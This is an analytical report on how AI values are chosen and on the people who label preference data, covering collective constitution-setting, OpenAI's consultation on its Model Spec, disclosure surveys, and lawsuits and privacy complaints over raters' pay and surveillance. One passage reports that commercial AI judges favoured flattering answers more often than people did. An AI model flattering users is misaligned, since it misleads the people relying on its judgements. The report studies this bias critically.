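In the original form of Constitutional AI, the developer chose the principles. Researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators later tried an alternative, Collective Constitutional AI, published in 2024. In Coyne's account, an outside group chosen for qualities such as representativeness selects the principles, and the judging model then extends that group's judgement instead of the developer's. This was an early attempt to give the public a say before training, and it does not describe how current Claude models get their principles.

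OpenAI consulted people about its Model Spec, a document it had already written to set out how its models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI said it had been running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes a consultation with just over 1,000 people living in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

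Participants did not read the Spec. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four responses to each and explained the ranking. They also scored ready-made criteria and wrote their own. OpenAI had generated three of the four responses to represent different opinions, so the choices did not all express the same values. It then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses by applying the Spec.

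On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If this figure counts pairs of responses, random rankings would agree on 50% of them, so 80% is equivalent to a kappa of about 0.6. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

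OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes to the Spec in two ways. A reasoning model proposed changes and tested whether they brought the AI rankings closer to the participants'. Separately, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, inferring from one conversation that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this preference. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

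In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence but had no authority. OpenAI chose the prompts, built the AI ranker and decided which changes to make, and it did not ask participants to approve the final proposals. It had a serious reason not to treat the results as binding, because participants gave their own preferences on particular prompts without necessarily considering wider effects, such as large-scale targeted political persuasion. A consultation that told people about these effects and gave them time for discussion would provide stronger evidence of what they would want after weighing the risks.

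### Where AI judges and people differ

The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two participants agreed with each other. If they agreed 80% of the time, the AI ranker matched a typical participant as well as another participant would, but if they agreed 95% of the time, it would be a poor substitute.

An AI label that matches the majority can also hide disagreement among raters. In the TikTok study, a GPT-based label matched the majority of six people on four example comments. The six people answered both of the study's questions unanimously for three of the comments, but split 4–2 on one question for the fourth, which described Germany's AfD party as being "against criminal Ukrainians". A developer who saw only the AI label would not know that two people had dissented. These four examples don't show how common the problem is.

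People and AI judges can also differ systematically. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, commercial models chose flattering answers more often than people did. A developer who replaced human raters with those judges would have made the trained model more inclined to flatter, even if the AI labels were more consistent.

High average agreement therefore isn't enough to justify replacing raters. A developer should compare AI judges with people separately on contested subjects and on known biases, and keep doing so as both models change. On factual questions, it should compare AI judges with checked answers instead, because people and AI judges may make the same mistake.

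### Whether written principles make values visible

Supporters of written principles argue that they show where a model's values come from. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes the Spec as a public reference point that people can use to understand, criticise and help improve the company's approach. This is an advantage over preference labels, because a critic can quote a principle and argue that it is wrong, but cannot easily tell from 40,000 comparisons what standard the raters applied.

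The main objection to written principles is that they move the choice of values to the people who write them and to the judging model. Chalkidis found that developers' documents are often unclear about who had the authority to set the objectives, and rarely explain which objective should take priority when two conflict. For example, a company can publish "be honest" and "be kind" without saying what its model should do when the truth would hurt someone.

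The judging model also has to interpret the words. OpenAI gives the example of the Spec's line "The model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum". Different readings can produce different rankings, and OpenAI acknowledges that the result depends partly on which model does the ranking. Its ranker had also learned from human preference data, so earlier raters' views may have influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Christian and colleagues' experiments suggest that the pretrained model can be another hidden influence, since reward models kept some of the leanings of the pretrained models they came from.

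Written principles reveal part of the standard, and a developer can measure how much they leave open by giving several judging models the same principles and comparisons and seeing where their verdicts differ. If two judges agreed on 95% of questions about honesty but only 70% of questions about politics, much of the decision on political questions would depend on which judge the developer chose. The developer could also keep one judge and change the principles. If the verdicts hardly changed, the published principles would be having little effect.

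Another method, Inverse Constitutional AI, uses a language model to propose principles that would explain people's preference labels. A developer could also apply it to a judging model's labels and compare the proposed principles with the published ones. If "prefer the longer answer" were among the proposed principles but not the published ones, the judge would probably be following a rule that nobody had approved.

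## Disclosure and legal responsibility for rating work

A developer can publish the principles behind its model without disclosing who made the preference labels, on what terms, or who is responsible for the results. The law treats harm from a label separately from harm to a rater. For example, a user is harmed when a model recommends an unsafe dose because raters approved such answers, while a rater is harmed when a vendor leaves hours of work unpaid. Either harm can occur without the other, because how well raters are treated does not determine whether their labels are accurate.

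### Who answers for a label

In the case of the unsafe dose, a rater chose the answer and a reviewer at the vendor approved the choice. The vendor had trained both. The developer wrote the guidelines, picked the aggregation rule, trained on the label and released the model. One label rarely changes a model's behaviour, and only the developer could have tested the finished model before release, so the developer is the obvious company to hold accountable to the user.

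Within the chain of developer, vendor and rater, most of the penalties fall on the rater. A vendor can reject a rater's work or suspend the account, and a developer can refuse a delivery. None of these steps corrects a bad guideline, and raters who follow one faithfully usually pass review.

European law will soon make it easier for an injured user to hold the developer responsible. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. If a defect causes injury, property damage or loss of data, the manufacturer is liable even if it was not careless. A user would not have to find the rater or the vendor. If the developer refuses to hand over court-ordered evidence, the court presumes the product was defective. But discrimination alone does not count as damage, so no one would be liable under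 the directive for a model that merely favours one group's values.

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. Katya's managers at Mercor spoke only of "the client", and a rater who doesn't know who the developer is cannot warn it that a guideline is producing bad answers. A rater who has signed a confidentiality agreement may also be afraid to approach a regulator or a journalist, even where the law protects such reports.

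Records of how raters were trained and tested can be lost when the work is subcontracted. A developer may receive labels with an identification number that only the subcontractor can match to a person. If that subcontractor loses the contract, its test results, training material and answers to raters' questions may be lost too. Without them, a developer that finds one mistaken label has no way to look for others that came from the same misunderstanding.

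### Who answers for the rater's treatment

Raters usually have a contract with a vendor or subcontractor, not with the developer. But the developer decides how much to spend on the work and sometimes how raters must do it, as Google did when it told GlobalLogic's raters not to skip unfamiliar subjects. The vendor can blame low pay on the developer's budget, and the developer can reply that the raters are not its employees.

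When courts decide whether a worker is an employee, they often look at who controlled the work, whatever the contract says. Detailed guidelines, close supervision and timed tasks are evidence that a rater is an employee, so a vendor that wants to keep its raters as independent contractors has a legal reason to train and supervise them less, even if the labels get worse.

### What developers disclose

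Chalkidis's 2025 survey is the fullest review of developers' documents. He asked ten questions about each of six model families and graded the answers from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete by the standards of open science). The questions covered the objectives, who chose them, which take priority when they conflict, the rating task, the raters, the prompts, and the filtering, volume, use and publication of the data. The table shows what he found about raters.

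| Model family | Early documents | Later documents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | About 40 contractors, their screening, demographics and guidelines | Nothing further from GPT-4 onwards |
| Anthropic's Claude | Mainly US raters from MTurk and Upwork, their demographics and excerpts from their instructions | A statement that data work platforms hire and manage the workers, with a list of tasks |
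| Meta's Llama | Llama 2's qualifying tests, but no number of raters or demographics | Nothing on selection; Llama 4's card mentions vendors |
| Google's Gemini | Diversity considered for "certain" projects; no details of screening or training | Nothing further |
| Google's Gemma | Nothing | Nothing |
| Alibaba's Qwen | Nothing | Nothing |

Developers were more open about their objectives. All six families aim for some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, a trio that Anthropic researchers proposed in 2021 because it was "simple and memorable". For three of the families, no document states who decided that these were the right objectives. Early papers from OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that leaving this decision to developers was a problem, but later documents omitted this acknowledgment.

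Developers disclosed information about the data less consistently. Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, while Google and Alibaba gave no figures. Anthropic explained in its early paper that it discarded comparisons in which the rater had only the weakest preference, which affects how its data should be interpreted. Only Anthropic published preference data from the projects surveyed, about 160,000 comparisons. In their most recent documents in the survey, OpenAI and Anthropic do not explain how they use labels from people, or whether they still do.

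Only early versions of GPT, Claude and Llama received high grades. Chalkidis suggests several reasons for the decline besides commercial secrecy. Newer reports concentrate on reasoning and other new abilities, the companies may have had little new to describe, and AI feedback has replaced much of the human work. He also argues that the companies' silence hides the contribution of the people who still do this work, which he calls "labor obfuscation".

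The grades are Chalkidis's judgement alone. He notes that Google may have seen no need to repeat in its Gemma reports what it had written about Gemini. But the missing answers don't depend on his grading, and he found no information on Gemma for six of the ten questions.

Chalkidis's survey stops in August 2025. Anthropic's 2026 cards for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 still acknowledge crowd workers. The Opus 5 section shares a page with two other topics, which leaves little room for figures on hiring, pay or agreement. The Fable 5 card doesn't list raters' labels separately among its data sources. Both cards fit the pattern he described, but they cannot show whether other developers have become more open.

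Companies can disclose much more when they want others to use their data. Nvidia did so for HelpSteer3 and Meta did so for Community Alignment, and neither identified any raters.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

A useful disclosure would let readers look for the problems that are known to affect labels. It would need at least eight items:

| Item | What to publish | Problem it could reveal |
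|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | The total, and how evenly they share the labels | A few people set the standard |
| Countries | Share of labels from each country | The raters don't resemble the users |
| Languages | Labels per language, and the share by fluent speakers | Raters judge text they only partly understand |
| Pay | Median earnings per hour worked, by country, including unpaid time | Raters lose money by checking carefully |
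| Selection | The tests, the pass marks and the share who passed | The tests screen out people who disagree with staff |
| Guideline versions | Dated texts, or a dated summary of each change | Old and new labels follow different rules |
| Agreement before filtering | Kappa or alpha on all items with several raters, and the share of items later dropped | Filtering hides disagreement |
| Aggregation rule | How several labels become one, including ties | A narrow majority decides everything |

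The total number of raters can be misleading without information on how the labels were distributed among them. For example, if a developer hires 1,000 raters but 50 of them make 80% of the labels, the work is as concentrated as if about 78 people had shared it equally. This figure comes from the formula for the effective sample size of a weighted sample, with each rater's share of the labels as a weight.

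Developers should disclose what share of their labels came from each country, since a company could truthfully advertise raters in 50 countries while 90% of its labels came from two of them. They should also state what share came from people and what share from AI judges, because the figures on raters mean little if a model made most of the labels.

Most of this could fit on two pages of a system card. Researchers could use it to rule out some explanations and identify which records to request, but it would not settle whose values a model reflects.

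### Privacy, trade secrets and gaming

Detailed figures can identify people. If a project has only one rater in Malta, publishing median pay by country reveals that person's income. A developer can avoid this by merging small countries into regions and leaving out any group of fewer than, say, ten raters. Releasing individual labels is riskier, because a rater's written comments may reveal an employer, an illness or a political view, even if the rater is listed by number instead of name.

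The trade-secret objection to publication is stronger for some items than for others. Detailed guidelines can reveal an unreleased product, and the price a developer pays its vendor could help competitors. The number of raters or their kappa score reveals much less. OpenAI published its InstructGPT guidelines in 2022 and has since published its Model Spec, so it doesn't regard every rule as a secret. A developer could publish its more sensitive guidelines a year late, or show them to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

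Companies would also adapt to whatever they had to report. A vendor could raise its agreement score by choosing easy items for double rating or by pressing raters to agree, as one worker said happened in GlobalLogic's meetings. It could lengthen its list of countries by hiring one person in each of 30 more. The agreement score would be harder to inflate if its definition required double-rated items to be a random sample and raters to submit their labels before any discussion. Reporting each country's share of labels would make token hiring obvious.

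Raters can exploit disclosure too. The developer should describe the kinds of attention checks it uses but keep the actual items secret, or raters who want to click through the work will learn to recognise them.

### What the law requires

No major law was written with the eight items in mind, but several apply to part of the chain.

| Law | Does it reach human feedback? | Who gets the information? |
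|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Yes, as training data and method | Regulators, on request |
| EU AI Act, training-data summary | Yes, but it doesn't ask about raters | Everyone |
| EU Platform Work Directive | It protects some raters but ignores the labels | Workers, their representatives and authorities |
| California's training-data law | Yes, as types of label | Everyone |

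The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Article 53 requires developers to document how they trained a model, what they designed it to optimise, and how they obtained, selected and cleaned the data. For the most capable models, the documentation must also cover alignment and fine-tuning where these apply. A developer that left human feedback out of the documentation would struggle to meet these requirements. But the Act doesn't specifically require developers to record the number of raters, their pay or how often they agree, and the public has no right to see the documents.

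The same article requires a public summary of the content used for training. The Commission's template for this summary covers every stage of training, including alignment, so the summary should include preference data. The template has sections for public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data, synthetic data and other sources. The Commission designed it largely to help copyright holders and others with a legal interest in the data, so a developer can complete it without saying where any rater lives.

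Another part of the Act requires a description of labelling procedures, but only for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Being powerful does not by itself make a chatbot high-risk. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these rules.

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps and websites, including online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides. EU countries had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026. It applies to work done in the EU even if the platform is based elsewhere. When the facts show that a platform directs and controls a worker, the law must presume that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must explain their automated decisions, give written reasons for suspending an account and let workers ask a person to review the decision. These rules could help raters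 who never learned why a reviewer had rejected their work.

The directive also requires platforms to tell authorities and workers' representatives how many people regularly work through them, their average hours and income, and which intermediaries are involved. This overlaps with the disclosure proposed above, but platforms don't have to publish the figures.

The directive does not protect a rater in Nairobi, even if the model is for European users. A vendor that manages its raters without automated monitoring or decisions may also fall outside the directive's definition of a platform. In an EU country that missed the deadline for putting the directive into national law, a rater generally cannot sue a private company under the directive alone.

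California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers to publish a summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI released to Californians since 2022, and its definition of training includes fine-tuning. Developers must give the sources or owners of datasets, the approximate number of data points, and whether they bought or licensed the data. If a dataset has labels, they must describe the types of label. This covers human feedback more directly than the EU template does, but developers could probably comply by writing "rankings of two responses". They don't have to disclose who made the rankings, and the law sets no penalty of its own. In December 2025, the developer xAI challenged the law in federal court, arguing among other things that it forces companies to give up trade secrets.

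### The complaints about Outlier

Older privacy law may give raters more information than the new AI laws do. noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale AI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It announced them on 27 October 2026 in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. noyb estimates that Scale's Outlier platform has more than 900,000 freelance workers.

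*Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that each complaint is on behalf of one Outlier worker. Two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands. A company with a main office in the EU would normally deal with one lead regulator. The complaints argue that Scale has no such office, so each worker complained in their own country. Four authorities may therefore examine similar facts and reach different conclusions.

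The workers allege that Outlier put advertising and analytics trackers on their devices, made them repeat face checks run by the company Persona, and never answered their requests for their own data. According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), the Dutch complaint relies on a recording of a worker's network traffic on 22 May 2026, which showed connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and others. The French complaint alleges that a tool called Fullstory logged cursor movements and typing.

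Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It told Reuters that it discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent, and that it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people correctly. A spokesperson said that a separate tool records time and screen activity on some projects, and that contributors choose to switch it on. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reported on 3 November that regulators had not established any wrongdoing.

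Much may depend on consent, which counts under the GDPR only if people can freely refuse. A rater who would lose paid work by refusing may not have that choice. Scale has a stronger case for face checks, since vendors have good reason to confirm that the qualified person is doing the rating. It is harder to see why preventing fraud would require sending data to an advertising network, if Outlier did so.

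Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025 and is also one of Scale's customers. If Outlier has a Facebook tracker, as the complaints allege, the tracker would send information about raters to a company that buys their work and owns nearly half of their vendor.

noyb has asked the regulators to investigate and consider fines. Collecting a fine could be difficult. French, Italian and Dutch authorities all fined Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company with no EU office, and struggled to get the money.

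Mercor, like Outlier, faces a dispute over raters' data. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026 that workers had sued Mercor for collecting and exposing their personal information (Bindley, 2026).

### American suits over employment status

Employment cases in the United States concern whether raters are really independent contractors, which determines whether they have a right to the minimum wage, overtime and breaks. The most advanced case is McKinney v. Scale AI, which a former contributor filed in San Francisco in December 2024. According to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a summary by a law firm that represents employees, the complaint alleged that Scale's software periodically captured workers' screens and that the company cut their pay when a task took longer than Scale had estimated.

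California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things: that it doesn't control the work, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the worker runs an independent business doing that kind of work. The second is especially hard for a vendor to prove, because it sells labelled data. A developer might find it easier, since it could argue that its business is selling models, but it would still have to prove the other two.

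Scale denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle a class action. A judge has given preliminary approval, and class members can object or withdraw before the final decision. The settlement covers people who lived in California while working for Scale, its affiliate Smart Ecosystem or the staffing firm HireArt between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. If 10,000 people shared the fund, each would get $1,250 before legal fees. No court has ruled on whether these raters were employees, and the settlement does not bind other vendors.

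Other cases are further from a result. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reported a similar proposed class action against Surge AI in California in May 2025. A worker sued Mercor in a federal court in Texas in May 2026. *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026) reported a month later that Mercor had asked the judge to send the case to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a court. Arbitration agreements often require each worker to bring a claim alone. Few lawyers would take a case worth a few hundred dollars, and a private decision sets no precedent for other raters.

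Public enforcement has not filled this gap. The US Department of Labor dropped an investigation of Scale in May 2025, according to Gazetteer SF. On the same day, a former worker, Chloe Agape, filed another suit that named both Scale, the vendor, and HireArt, the staffing firm. Suing both makes it harder for either to blame a company that is not part of the case.

### The Kenyan cases against Meta

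Court cases in Kenya test whether workers can hold the company at the top of a contracting chain responsible when it is based in another country. The workers were content moderators who reviewed Facebook posts rather than comparing chatbot answers, but the contracts have a similar structure. Daniel Motaung worked in Nairobi for Sama, a contractor to Meta. In 2022, he sued both companies, alleging that he had been exploited and that Sama had dismissed him for trying to organise a union. In 2023, more than 180 other moderators sued Meta, Sama and another contractor, Majorel, alleging that Sama had dismissed them unlawfully and that Majorel had then refused to hire them.

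Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was a foreign company that didn't operate in Kenya. In June 2023, a judge in the larger case provisionally treated Meta as the moderators' main employer and Sama as its agent. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected Meta's objections and allowed both cases to proceed. The court did not decide whether Meta or its contractors had broken the law.

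The ruling matters to raters mainly because it weakens the argument that a developer can be sued only in its home country. Raters' cases might still turn out differently, because Meta's moderators applied Meta's rules to Meta's platform for long periods, which is strong evidence that Meta controlled their work. A rater who spends three weeks on an anonymous project may not know which developer to sue.

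### What standards, audits and worker organisations can enforce

Developers sometimes cite voluntary standards. In the Gemini documentation that Chalkidis reviewed, Google says its data collection meets its own best practices, which it based on guidance from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies. The Partnership cannot fine a member that ignores the guidance. A developer can make such a standard binding by writing it into its contract with a vendor, but then usually only the developer can enforce it. The contract could also let raters enforce the standard directly and require the vendor to impose the same terms on its subcontractors.

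A public promise has some legal force even without such a contract. If a company advertises fair pay for raters and knows the claim is false, consumer-protection authorities in many countries can treat it as deception. Deception is easier to prove when the promise is specific, which gives companies a reason to keep their statements vague.

Audits can establish facts that a published promise cannot. An auditor with access to payment records could compare advertised and actual hourly earnings, and one with the raw labels could recalculate agreement between raters before any labels were filtered out. Much depends on who appoints the auditor, because a vendor that pays for its own audit can choose a lenient firm or leave out its subcontractors. Fairwork, a research project based at Oxford, scores platforms on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, and is not their contractor.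 A low score can embarrass a platform, but Fairwork has no power to order payments.

Worker organisations have produced information that developers do not publish. The survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, for example, is one of the few sources on how often American raters lack time or training. Worker organisations can also help members bring claims and, if an employer recognises them, negotiate an agreement that a court or arbitrator will enforce.

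That last step is hard for raters who are independent contractors. American labour law gives them no right to bargain collectively, and agreeing on a minimum price among themselves could break competition law. But under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2022, many self-employed people who work alone can bargain together. The Platform Work Directive also requires platforms to provide a way for workers to contact each other privately, which is important for workers who have never met a colleague.

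Raters who win better terms from a vendor can still lose them if the developer ends the vendor's contract. Google ended its contract with Appen the year after Appen's raters won a pay rise. An agreement with the vendor alone could not have prevented this. The developer would also have to sign it, or promise to keep the same raters and terms when it changes vendors.
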